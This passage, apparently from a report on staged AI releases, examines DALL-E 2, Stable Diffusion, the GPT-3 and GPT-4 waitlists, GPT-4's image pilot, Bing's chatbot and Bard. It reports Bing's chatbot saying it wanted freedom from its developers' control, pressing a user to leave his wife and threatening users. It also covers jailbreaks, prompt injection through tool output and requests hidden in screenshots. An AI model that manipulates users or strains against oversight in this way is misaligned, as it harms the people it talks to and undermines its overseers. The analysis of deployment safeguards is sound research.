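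The ban on uploads lasted about three months. On 19 September OpenAI emailed users that they could again upload and edit photographs with faces. *Editing photos with faces on DALL·E is back* (Nono.MA, 2022) reproduces the message. Users had told OpenAI that they missed trying hairstyles on themselves and changing the backgrounds of family photographs. A reconstructive surgeon had used DALL-E to help patients picture the results of an operation, and filmmakers wanted to edit scenes with people in them. OpenAI said that stronger filters and new ways to detect and respond to misuse had made these uses safe enough.

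The preview and beta usefully showed OpenAI how a safeguard burdened the people it affected. A company testing only with red teamers might have missed the surgeon. But OpenAI loosened the rule in response without offering figures to show that the new protections worked as well as the ban. Its policy still required the consent of anyone in an uploaded photograph. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) noted that it was unclear how OpenAI would enforce this, since a picture doesn't show whether the person in it agreed. Creative Bloq, a design magazine, reported that many people had already found ways around the old ban.

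OpenAI had already lifted the most concrete restriction it introduced during the preview when it ended the waitlist nine days later. The September email left the block on depicting public figures in place, and OpenAI had to decide again how to handle real people when it released its video generator, Sora.

### Stable Diffusion's shorter experiment

During DALL-E's beta, Stability AI tried to stage the release of Stable Diffusion, a rival model whose weights it meant to publish. More than 10,000 people first tested it through the chat service Discord. The *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reports that they were making 1.7 million pictures a day. That was nearly as many as DALL-E's 1.5 million users would make a day in September. On 10 August, Stability AI announced that it would give the weights to about 1,000 researchers before releasing them to the public.

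Stable Diffusion's weights leaked before the public release, 12 days into the hosted stage by Solaiman's count. Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, used the leaked model to make pornographic deepfakes of celebrities. AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* dates the incident to 17 August, a week after the announcement to researchers.

Weights are hard to keep private once they have been sent to 1,000 people. Even if each recipient had only a one in 1,000 chance of passing them on, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 63 per cent. Meta had this problem in March 2023, when it let researchers download its LLaMA language models through an application form. The weights soon leaked, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) recounts.

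On 18 August, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) put the public release "in the coming weeks". It came on 22 August. The leak gave Stability AI less reason to wait, but nobody can say for certain that it hurried the release, because the company had always promised it soon and did not mention the leak when it published the weights.

The abuse on 4chan before the wider release was as specific a safety finding as any from DALL-E's preview, but little in the release addressed it. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a licence that made users responsible for ethical use and a safety classifier that removed unwanted pictures by default. The company said it had drawn on data from its beta tests. But users could adjust the classifier, and the recommended weights differed from the researchers' version only by a few extra training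 steps.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) is more critical of the preparation. The beta reportedly included no red teaming for sexual images of real people made without their consent, and anyone who downloaded the model could easily switch off the classifier. In September, a technique called DreamBooth let users adapt such models to a particular person from three to five photographs, so they could target private individuals as well as celebrities. Pornography made with offshoots of Stable Diffusion quickly spread online, including pictures that resembled real people. OpenAI could ban face uploads in June and allow them again in September, but Stability AI gave up that kind of control when it published the weights.

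### Price, rivals and the speed of opening

OpenAI said that a better safety system had made each expansion of access possible. Payment probably explains more of the jump in July than the safety improvements do. In its September timeline, OpenAI wrote that the paid beta "enabled onboarding over 1 million users".

Under the new terms, people received 50 free credits in their first month and 15 in each later month, and could buy 115 more for $15. Each credit covered one prompt, which returned four pictures, so pictures made with bought credits cost about 3 cents each. The free allowance was still generous, since a million newcomers who used all of it in their first month would have made 200 million pictures at OpenAI's expense.

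By late September, 1.5 million users were making a little over 2 million pictures a day, or about 40 per user each month. Fifteen free credits covered up to 60. The average user therefore didn't need to buy any, and the revenue must have come from a minority of heavy users. The credits probably mattered as much for capping demand as for revenue, because they let OpenAI ration computing power by price instead of by queue.

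The timing of both expansions is consistent with competitive pressure. Midjourney, another image generator, opened its beta to everyone in mid-July, shortly before OpenAI invited a million people. Stable Diffusion was released publicly five weeks before OpenAI dropped the waitlist, and VentureBeat, a technology news site, discussed OpenAI's announcement in the context of both launches. In early June, OpenAI had told Platformer that it had not decided whether DALL-E would ever become generally available. Brundage, then at OpenAI, had told Vox in the spring that some of the company's researchers were keen to release DALL-E 2 because others were catching up.

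This evidence doesn't prove that OpenAI opened DALL-E because of its rivals. OpenAI had just invited a million people and started charging them, so it had its own reasons to keep growing. But it gave only weak safety grounds for ending the waitlist. It cited stronger filters and better detection without giving figures, and it had set no target beforehand that DALL-E had to meet before it opened to everyone.

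The preview may even have helped create the competition. OpenAI had warned in its risk document that showing what the technology could do might lead others to invest more in it, and Stability AI later named DALL-E 2 among the systems whose insights it had used. Once anyone could download Stable Diffusion, a waitlist could still keep a determined person from making deepfakes with DALL-E, but not from making them with other systems.

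## Were the GPT-3 and GPT-4 waitlists about safety or computing capacity?

DALL-E 2's waitlist limited both possible harm and the load on OpenAI's computers, and the two are hard to separate using what the company published. They are easier to separate for its language models. OpenAI gave safety as its reason for limiting access to GPT-3 in 2020, and computing capacity as its reason for limiting developers' access to GPT-4 in 2023. It also opened GPT-4's text and image input on different schedules, so the model was at two stages of access at once.

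| Access stage | Began | Wider release | Reason for limiting access | Reason for widening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 API | June 2020 | November 2021, to developers in supported countries | OpenAI could not foresee every consequence | Progress with safeguards |
| GPT-4 API, text | March 2023 | July 2023, to developers who had paid before | Balancing capacity with demand | No safety reason; later steps depended on computing power |
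| GPT-4 image input | March 2023 | September 2023, to paying ChatGPT users | Preparing for wider availability | Tests had helped to settle how to release it responsibly |

### GPT-3's two gates

On 11 June 2020 OpenAI released its first commercial product, an API for GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, to chosen developers. OpenAI (2020) wrote that it was starting with a private beta instead of general availability because it could not anticipate all the consequences of the technology. The first participants included the discussion site Reddit, the study app Quizlet and the Middlebury Institute, which had already studied GPT-2.

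OpenAI also wanted revenue, which was the first reason it gave for selling access instead of publishing the weights. It added that few organisations could afford to run such large models, and that a hosted service would let it respond to misuse. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that the beta would be free and last two months, but the waitlist lasted 17 months. OpenAI (2020) said the API had drawn tens of thousands of applications by September 2020.

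A developer needed an invitation to experiment with the model, then had to pass a review before opening a finished application to the public. OpenAI asked who the users would be, how risky the application was and what the developer would do about misuse. It worried most about applications that let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject, and considered an application safer if the developer limited the topic or had a person check the output.

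### The misuse OpenAI expected and the misuse it saw

The fullest account of what the company learned is OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (Brundage et al., 2022). OpenAI had prepared mainly for *influence operations*, organised campaigns to sway the public with misleading content. It expected misleading political text from GPT-3, and malicious software from Codex, a related model that writes code. It stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, but they had a much wider range of purposes than it had prepared for. The paper's two examples are spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

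OpenAI had at least partly foreseen spam, since in June 2020 it listed spam among the uses for which it would cut off access. Part of what it learned was that some kinds of misuse it had foreseen were more common than it had expected. Red teamers could not easily have discovered this, because only real use shows how many people want to misuse a model.

OpenAI also tested one of its safeguards, a cap on the length of GPT-3's answers. It had set the cap because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand, and it assumed that propagandists would want the same from GPT-3. When it tried out longer text with a small number of customers, it found that the cap had little effect on how often users broke its rules. It came to think that short posts, which a length cap does not prevent, might be the greater danger because they can draw attention to misleading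 content.

This is the best evidence that OpenAI learned something from opening GPT-3 slowly. The company built a safeguard based on a prediction, tested the safeguard on a few customers, and changed its mind after seeing the result. But it published no violation rates from the trial, so outsiders can't judge how strong the result was.

OpenAI says it changed its detection work in response to the misuse it saw. It built classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm, and used them to clean the training data of later models. It admitted that it had at first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project, and had filtered toxic text less aggressively than it might have. It had also been slow to act on some misuse for which it had no clear policy.

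### Why the GPT-3 waitlist ended

OpenAI dropped the GPT-3 waitlist on 18 November 2021 and credited "safety progress" (OpenAI, 2021). It pointed to a free content filter, monitoring for misuse, and a new series of models that followed instructions better. The most concrete restriction in the announcement was a ban on adult content, which OpenAI imposed because its system could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

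OpenAI remained cautious when it ended the GPT-3 waitlist. Anyone in a supported country could now experiment with the model, but OpenAI still reviewed applications built on it before they went live. Tens of thousands of developers were already using the platform, so OpenAI had watched a fairly large group before it opened access.

The evidence linking the misuse to the end of the waitlist is still weak. OpenAI published its lessons more than three months after the waitlist ended, and did not say which misuse it had found while the waitlist was in place. It also did not give a rate of misuse. "Hundreds" of actors among "tens of thousands" of developers could mean anything from 0.2 to 5 per cent, and some of the people OpenAI stopped may have been using a developer's application rather than the API itself. The company said it was looking for ways to share statistics on safety incidents that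 year.

OpenAI removed the second gate, its review of applications before launch, in early 2023. *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, which OpenAI published on 1 March, said that better automated monitoring had made the review unnecessary. OpenAI also said it had approved the overwhelming majority of applications, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps*. The high approval rate may mean that the review caught little, or that it discouraged people with bad ideas from applying or pushed developers to add protections first. Either way, OpenAI gave up its most direct check on risky applications two weeks before it started a waitlist for GPT-4, a more capable model.

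### Who got into the GPT-4 queue first

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Guzman (2023) reported in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* that OpenAI was offering it through ChatGPT's $20-a-month subscription, and that companies including Stripe, Khan Academy and Duolingo were putting it into their products. Other developers had to join the waitlist for the API.

Safety is therefore an unlikely reason for the queue, at least in the simplest sense, since a stranger with $20 could already try to get harmful text out of GPT-4. The API does pose an extra risk, because a program can send it requests automatically. OpenAI set a default limit of 200 requests a minute, or 288,000 a day, within a separate limit on the total amount of text. Mass production of this kind had worried the company in 2020, but it did not give that as a reason for the queue, and developers got the same default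 limits as soon as they were admitted.

Applicants posted OpenAI's waitlist email in *How Long Is GPT4 Wait List?*, a thread on a robotics company's forum. In the email, OpenAI said it would send invitations gradually "to balance capacity with demand", starting with developers who had already built something with the API. People could also move up the queue if OpenAI accepted a test they contributed to *OpenAI Evals*, a public collection of tests for language models.

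Limited computing capacity can explain how many people OpenAI admitted each week, but not whom it chose. OpenAI favoured existing developers, which rewarded customers and meant that the first users were people whose past use it could check. It also favoured people who wrote tests, which gave it information about the model's faults, though mostly about quality rather than safety. The example it gave contributors to follow was a set of ten logic puzzles that GPT-4 got wrong. Someone who showed that the model miscounted would have qualified as easily as someone who showed that it gave dangerous advice, and OpenAI did not ask in its email what applicants intended to build.

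OpenAI rationed the long version of GPT-4 more tightly than the rest. It could handle almost 33,000 *tokens*, the pieces into which a model divides text, or about 50 pages. The standard version could handle a little over 8,000, or about 12 pages. In the usual design, the model compares each token with the others, so four times as much text requires about 16 times as many comparisons. According to a reply in *Gpt-4-32k => The model*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers could get the long version only by submitting a test. Processing 50 pages would clearly cost more than processing 12, but it is hard to see why it would be so much more dangerous.

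### What changed when the GPT-4 API opened

OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (June 2023) promised to invite many more people from the waitlist and said the company intended to end the waitlist with a new version of GPT-4. The main improvement in that version was *function calling*, which lets the model produce a structured request for another program, for instance to send an email. In the same post, OpenAI warned that prompt injection through text returned by an outside tool was still unsolved, and advised developers to rely on trusted tools and have users confirm important actions. The company evidently did not think it had to solve this problem before ending the waitlist.

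The GPT-4 API opened on 6 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches its GPT-4 API into general availability* (2023). Every existing API developer with a record of successful payments could now use the standard version. Millions had asked for access since March, compared with tens of thousands of applications for GPT-3 in its first few months. OpenAI planned to admit new developers by the end of July and then raise usage limits "depending on compute availability".

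OpenAI announced no new safeguard as its reason for opening access. It said that its chat format lowered the risk of prompt injection by separating a user's text from the developer's instructions, but it had introduced that format in March. Requiring a payment record may deter some abuse, because it ties an account to a customer. However, OpenAI did not describe the requirement as a safety measure, and any business that wanted reliable customers first would also ask for one.

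OpenAI called the July opening "general availability", though newcomers were still waiting. A later reply in *Unable to access GPT4 API*, another thread on its forum, told a developer that nobody needed to apply any more but that access still depended on available computing power.

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met privately with about 20 developers in London, and one of them, Raza Habib, published notes. Habib's *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman* (2023) describes a company extremely short of *GPUs*, the specialised chips that run AI models. The shortage made the API slow and unreliable, and kept OpenAI from offering more people the version of GPT-4 that could handle longer texts. Habib also wrote that Altman did not think existing models were dangerous. If so, Altman is very unlikely to have seen the waitlist as an important safeguard.

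Habib's notes are second-hand. Kahn (2023) reported in *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout* that Habib's post came down at OpenAI's request, and that neither Habib nor OpenAI immediately answered questions about it. But the notes match OpenAI's public prediction at the launch that it would be "severely capacity constrained".

Altman emphasized something different to politicians. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he said that OpenAI released new models cautiously to gradually larger groups and made improvements based on what it learned. The testimony is dated 22 June, two weeks before the API opened. His account fairly describes the GPT-3 beta, but he was describing the company's general practice and did not mention the GPT-4 waitlist or anything OpenAI learned from it.

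A slow release could also have lowered the risk, discussed in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, that a launch might provoke rivals into a race and weaken safety standards. OpenAI recruited expert forecasters, who predicted that waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly would reduce the pressure to race. The company had already spent six months on safety work, partly because of this risk, and released GPT-4 in March. The waitlist for developers did little to delay or quieten the launch, because GPT-4 was already in ChatGPT and in the news.

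### What blind testers found in GPT-4's image input

In 2022, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 to interpret pictures, but in March 2023 it gave this ability only to Be My Eyes, an app for blind people. Be My Eyes used it to build Be My AI, which describes photographs that people take with their phones. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested the tool between March and early August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). By September there were 16,000 testers, who together requested 25,000 descriptions a day.

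Rare mistakes became easier to find as the test grew. At the September rate of about 1.6 descriptions per person, 200 testers would have asked for roughly 310 a day. A mistake that occurred once in 1,000 descriptions would have turned up about every three days in the small group and 25 times a day in the large one.

But testers could report only the mistakes they noticed, and many could not compare a description with the picture. They tended to discover an error when they acted on it. One learned that a dish Be My AI had confidently described was not on the menu. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces* reported that the tool described nonexistent buttons on a remote control to Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand. The pilot was therefore a poor way to measure how often the model was wrong, although it was a good way to learn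 how people would rely on it.

OpenAI improved the model during the pilot. Be My Eyes saw fewer and less severe errors as the test went on, and testers noticed that the tool got better at reading printed text. Neither company published an error rate. Be My Eyes warned people not to use it to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross a street, and said the tool could not replace a white cane or guide dog. Users could switch to a human volunteer if they doubted an answer.

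These warnings covered the most dangerous mistakes but not the ones that testers had described. Be My Eyes' *Announcing 'Be My AI'* (2023) still recommended the tool for reading restaurant menus and the buttons on household appliances. That is defensible, since misreading a menu is less harmful than misreading a medicine dose, and the company said that users might still get false answers.

### The argument over faces

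Testers repeatedly asked Be My AI to describe faces. They wanted to know what the people they met looked like, check their own appearance and enjoy family photographs, as sighted people can. OpenAI instead restricted these descriptions. By July the app had stopped describing faces to Mosen and gave a message that it had obscured them for privacy. Mosen was disappointed and thought blind people should have the same information as sighted people.

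Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, said the model could recognise mainly public figures and might misname someone who was only slightly famous. OpenAI was also concerned about laws in Illinois and European countries that require companies to get consent before using data about a person's face. It also feared that the model would make improper remarks about people's gender or emotions.

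Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) distinguished identifying a person, which raises hard legal questions, from describing features such as a beard or a smile. Blurring faces had prevented both. The company wanted only descriptions, at least for now. OpenAI accepted the distinction and wrote in its system card that it was designing a way for Be My AI to describe faces without naming anyone. As with DALL-E 2's ban on uploading faces, early users had shown OpenAI which people a safeguard disadvantaged.

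### The developer alpha

OpenAI also let more than 1,000 people test image input in a three-month "developer alpha". It examined samples of their activity from July and August, looking in particular for attempts to identify people, get medical advice and solve *CAPTCHAs*, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs.

About 20 per cent of the sampled requests asked for a general explanation or description of a picture, with questions such as "what", "where" or "who is this?" When OpenAI looked more closely, it found requests to diagnose an illness, recommend a treatment or advise on taking medicine, and several that raised privacy concerns. It didn't publish how common any of these were. The 20 per cent includes harmless questions about objects and places, so it is a poor measure of how many people wanted to identify a stranger.

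OpenAI says these data helped it refine its tests, models and safeguards. The version it released would refuse to identify people from their pictures, to state sensitive traits such as race, or to guess at qualities a picture can't show, such as someone's personality. In internal tests it refused more than 98 per cent of requests to identify people and all requests for unfounded guesses about them.

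These refusals came largely from the work of red teamers, who found that early versions produced stereotypes when asked to choose between options and explain the choice. OpenAI used examples from their work to train the model not to make such guesses. Doctors and other medically trained red teamers found that it could confuse left and right on a scan, and OpenAI concluded that the model was unfit for any medical purpose. The alpha showed that people would ask for medical advice anyway, which made the warning more necessary, but the experts provided the evidence that the advice was unreliable.

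OpenAI's response to CAPTCHA solving was weaker. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton University, got the model to read a CAPTCHA during the early access period, and OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that a widely available CAPTCHA solver could help people get around security checks. OpenAI measured this ability and looked for it in the alpha, but none of the new safeguards it listed was specifically meant to block it.

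The pilot had a clearer effect on what the model was still allowed to do. OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) explains that Be My Eyes users valued being able to discuss pictures that happened to include people, as when someone might want help with a television's settings while an actor was on the screen. OpenAI restricted what ChatGPT could say about the people but let it discuss the rest of the picture, although a ban on every picture containing a person would have been simpler and stricter.

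### How far the comparison holds

GPT-4's text waitlist and image pilot are useful to compare because they involved the same company and underlying model and began in the same month. The text waitlist had the features of capacity rationing, since OpenAI gave capacity as the reason for it, expanded access as capacity allowed and recorded no safety findings from it. For the image pilot, OpenAI chose testers who would depend on the feature, studied what they asked for and adjusted the release, so only the pilot passes the test for a safety purpose.

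Timing partly explains the difference in the published record, however. OpenAI wrote GPT-4's original system card for the launch in March, when the developers' queue was only beginning, so the card could not include anything learned from it. It wrote the card for image input in September, after six months of early use. It published no new card in July, when the API opened to paying developers. OpenAI monitored its API for misuse throughout, and may well have found things between March and July that it never published.

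OpenAI also had less left to learn about text. It had sold access to GPT-3 for nearly three years and run ChatGPT since November 2022, and had learned from both how people misuse a language model. It had no such experience with a chatbot that could look at users' photographs. It might therefore have run a careful pilot for images and a simple queue for text, even if its motives were the same for both.

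The comparison is weakest in assuming that capacity mattered only for text. According to Habib's notes, OpenAI could not extend image input to everyone until more GPUs came online in 2024. OpenAI released it sooner, in September 2023, but only to ChatGPT's paying subscribers and business customers, which is consistent with a continuing shortage. Some users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot had also received it by then, with faces blurred. OpenAI may have had to wait for chips anyway and used the time for research. The findings would still be real, but the pilot would not be evidence that OpenAI delayed a product for safety.

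OpenAI did set at least one measurable goal. People had begun to hide forbidden requests in screenshots, where a filter for typed text would miss them, and the company wanted the complete system to refuse every such request in a set of tests. It reports that it met this goal before the release. But it disclosed the goal only afterwards, and the tests used prepared screenshots rather than the pictures that early users had sent.

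OpenAI set no comparable condition for face descriptions, the problem that blind testers had raised most insistently. On 18 September, a week before the wider release, Be My Eyes was still telling its users that it might not be able to offer full descriptions of faces in the short term. OpenAI released image input with that work unfinished, so finishing it cannot have determined the release date.

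## What did early users find in Microsoft's and Google's first chatbots?

Members of the public were using GPT-4 before OpenAI announced it. *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone* (Morris, 2023) reports that Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, had put an early version into its Bing search chatbot five weeks before the announcement. Microsoft launched this "new Bing" as a limited preview on 7 February 2023 (Microsoft, 2023). Anyone could try some sample questions, but people had to join a waitlist for full access.

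BGR's *Over A Million People Have Signed Up To Try The AI-Powered Version* reported that more than a million people joined the waitlist within 48 hours, and several million were on it a week after the launch. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge progress from first month* reported over a million preview users in early March, but SiliconANGLE quoted the same post as referring to "millions of active users". By mid-March people still had to join the list but hardly had to wait. Microsoft (2023) formally ended the waitlist on 4 May, 86 days after opening it, and from then on required only a Microsoft account.

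### What happened in long conversations

The first reports of trouble came within a week. *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) described the complaints on 14 February. That evening Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to the chatbot for two hours, and his column about it made the problem widely known.

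Roose (2023), in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, admits to pushing the chatbot on purpose. Roose asked about its rules and its wishes, then introduced Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the mind a person hides, and asked the chatbot to describe its own. It replied that it was tired of being controlled by the Bing team and wanted to be free and alive. Later it called itself Sydney, declared its love for Roose and insisted that Roose was unhappily married. When Roose changed the subject and asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice with links, then went back to declaring its love.

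Other early users argued with the chatbot or were threatened by it for trying to break its rules. Roose did not think it was sentient, and suggested that it might be drawing on science fiction or following the lead of the questions. He worried that such a system could influence people and sometimes persuade them to do harm.

One of Microsoft's safeguards worked during Roose's conversation. When the chatbot wrote about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes, a filter apparently replaced the message with an error notice. But nothing stopped the chatbot from telling Roose to leave his wife, so the filter evidently caught dangerous subjects better than manipulation.

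### Why Microsoft's own tests had missed it

Microsoft had tested extensively before the launch. *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's account of its safety work, says that red teamers began probing GPT-4 in the late summer of 2022 and later put the Bing chatbot through many rounds of attacks. Microsoft also automated some of the testing. Its experts wrote templates for conversations that might produce harmful content, a program played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the results. Staff refined the labelling guidelines until GPT-4's labels largely agreed with those of human reviewers.

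This method can check thousands of conversations, but only of the kinds the experts thought to include. Microsoft's examples of the harms it measured are harmful content, claims that the search results don't support, and *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. None of these clearly covers a chatbot that becomes hostile or infatuated after an hour. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said the company had not expected testers to have hours-long conversations that strayed into personal matters, according to NPR's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023).

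Microsoft had built a search tool, but some people used it for company or entertainment. In its review of the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft acknowledged that it had not fully foreseen this use. The review also reported that 71 per cent of ratings for the AI-written answers were favourable, but an overall satisfaction score reveals little about a fault confined to long conversations.

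The review traced the problems to conversations of 15 or more questions and offered two explanations. A very long conversation could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also tended to copy the user's tone, so an emotional or aggressive user could get similar replies. Roose's transcript fits this account well. The reply about wanting to be free and alive answered his sixteenth message, after a series of questions about feelings.

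Mehdi called the bad cases "a handful" among about a million testers. That may be true of the cases Microsoft knew about, but long conversations were not especially rare. In a 17 February update, *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft wrote that about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. It didn't say how many of these went wrong, so outsiders can't work out how common the fault was.

### The cap and how Microsoft loosened it

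The 17 February update also announced a limit of five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one exchange. After the fifth exchange, users had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier text so that it could no longer confuse the model.

Many users complained that they wanted longer conversations back. Microsoft began to relax the limits four days later and had quadrupled both by the end of March.

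| 2023 | Exchanges per conversation | Exchanges per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 |

Microsoft's first cap on conversation length would have ended Roose's conversation long before the shadow self came up, but it also cut off anyone using the chatbot to plan a complicated trip. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023) reported an increase to 20, which would have let Roose get past the sixteenth message. The new limit was also above the length at which Microsoft had first noticed trouble, so by then the company must have been relying on other changes.

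Microsoft had made several changes to Bing Chat. The chatbot now ended a conversation when someone asked about its feelings or about Sydney, and users could choose between precise, balanced and creative replies. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* reported that Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, said the chatbot needed a new version of its standing instructions before conversations could get longer. Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* reported that Mehdi credited steady engineering progress when the limit rose to ten turns per conversation.

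Microsoft therefore seems to have loosened the cap as it repaired the model, which is how a temporary safeguard ought to work. But it gave no figures for how often long conversations still went wrong each time it raised the cap. Users were also pressing for a looser cap, so outsiders can't tell whether that pressure or the repairs determined how quickly Microsoft raised it.

### The earlier complaints from India

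Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft made a similar argument when it first relaxed the cap. *The new Bing and Edge* said that internal testing would not typically turn up such long conversations, and that a limited preview was meant to find unusual uses.

This would be a nearly perfect example of staged access working if Microsoft had not already run an earlier stage. It had been testing a chat feature codenamed Sydney in India since late 2020. On 23 November 2022 a user there, Deepa Gupta, complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had turned rude after being compared unfavourably with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, Sydney replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could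 not confirm that the replies were authentic but noted that they closely resembled those from February.

*Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that another user on the forum wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered did not seem to know what the complaint was about. In February 2023 Parakhin wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without any such complaints, but he later acknowledged that the team had apparently missed some cases. Ben Schmidt, who drew attention to the forum post, believed that Indonesia had been another of these markets.

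Microsoft's account of which model it tested in India has changed. In 2023 it said the feature ran on "earlier models". In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said some OpenAI employees believed Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India in 2022. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint deployment safety board to review new models before release. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop the wider launch after learning that Bing was behaving strangely. Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, replied that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the board had approved the 2023 launch, according to a New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald.

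Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes a passage from the investigation in which Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, recalls that the missing safety review "was kind of completely ignored".

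The confirmation doesn't show which model Gupta was using. If it was GPT-4, users in India had found much the same fault in much the same model more than two months before the American launch. If it was an older model, their complaints were still a warning about how such chatbots behave when provoked. Either way, part of Microsoft's problem was that nobody responsible for the chatbot had read what its testers wrote. In the February preview, by contrast, one of the testers was Roose, who wrote for the New York Times. Microsoft changed the product the day after his column appeared, although it had already described the problem in its first-week review.

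### Was Bing's waitlist there to find faults?

On launch day Microsoft said that it wanted feedback to improve its models as it expanded the preview. Wanting feedback doesn't by itself explain why Microsoft limited access. Its *Experience Guide* (2023), written for preview users, mentions "optimize capacity" alongside refining the product and fixing bugs. The clearest safety reason appears in Microsoft's account of its safety work, which it updated in April, after the Sydney episode. It says that limiting the number of users lets the company see how people misuse the chatbot and respond before a broader release.

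The way Microsoft ran the waitlist suggests that it had other purposes as well. Microsoft gave priority to people who had made Bing their default search engine and Edge their default browser, and who had installed the Bing app. Windows Central's *Microsoft explains why you don't have the new Bing with ChatGPT yet* quotes the company as saying that this would "optimize the initial experience". Someone's default browser seems unlikely to affect the risk of hostile replies, but the policy was also an effective way to win users from Google. About a third of the preview's users were new to Bing.

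Capacity also affected how quickly Microsoft admitted people. OnMSFT's *Microsoft continues to approve “lots” of Bing waitlist requests* (2023) reported that on 27 February, ten days after the cap, a Microsoft vice president wrote that the systems were "holding up well" and that the company would therefore keep approving people. Microsoft had just had its busiest days of approvals. If safety had been the main concern, approvals would probably have slowed after such a public failure. In Microsoft's defence, the cap also applied to new users and had already removed the conditions in which the worst replies appeared.

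TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to put the model into Bing more slowly.

Bing's preview nevertheless passes the test for a safety purpose more clearly than DALL-E 2's. Users found a specific fault, Microsoft described the conditions that produced it, and within days the company limited the number of exchanges, explicitly linking the limit to the finding. Microsoft's April account still listed the limit as a safeguard, shortly before the waitlist ended. The waitlist also rationed computing power and rewarded customers, but neither makes the finding less useful.

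It is less certain how much the waitlist helped. It kept several million people waiting while Microsoft responded, so fewer people met the chatbot at its worst. But early users, who were free to talk to it for hours, found the fault in the first week. A few thousand such users would probably have been enough to reveal it, if Microsoft had read their complaints.

### LaMDA, Bard and the trusted testers

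Google had begun with much narrower access. In August 2022 it started admitting small groups of people in the United States to AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying its conversational language model, LaMDA. The app offered three limited demonstrations instead of a general chatbot. In one, users could talk only about dogs, and Google wanted to see whether LaMDA would stay on the subject when they tried to change it. These limits made an ugly conversation less likely, but they also kept people from using the system for their own purposes, as Bing's users could.

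On 6 February 2023, the day before Bing's launch, Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on a smaller version of LaMDA that Google said needed less computing power and could therefore reach more people. Neuron Makers notes that Bard opened first to a small group of trusted testers. Google said it would combine their feedback with its own tests of quality and safety. It opened a waitlist in the United States and Britain on 21 March and dropped it on 10 May, when Bard became available in more than 180 countries. Bard took 93 days from announcement to open access, a week longer than Bing.

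Competition probably affected that timetable. The AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* says ChatGPT's release probably pushed other companies to release their own chatbots, and in it the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, describes "a race to the bottom". Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Google employees who tried Bard before the March launch had warned colleagues about dangerous answers, including advice on landing a plane that would have caused a crash. Because these warnings came from staff, they don't show what the trusted testers contributed.

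When Google opened the waitlist for Bard, it wrote that it had learned a lot from testing, which is too general to count as a safety finding. It also limited the number of exchanges in a conversation to keep replies helpful and on topic, the same safeguard Microsoft had adopted a month earlier. Google may have learned that Bard needed this limit from its own testers or from public reports about Bing.

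Google still uses trusted testers, and in May 2026 it opened its agent Gemini Spark to them first. The "power users" it now recruits for the Gemini app are more likely than most people to have the long, odd conversations that exposed Bing's fault, though such conversations may upset them less.

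## What did limited access to Sora find, and what ended it?

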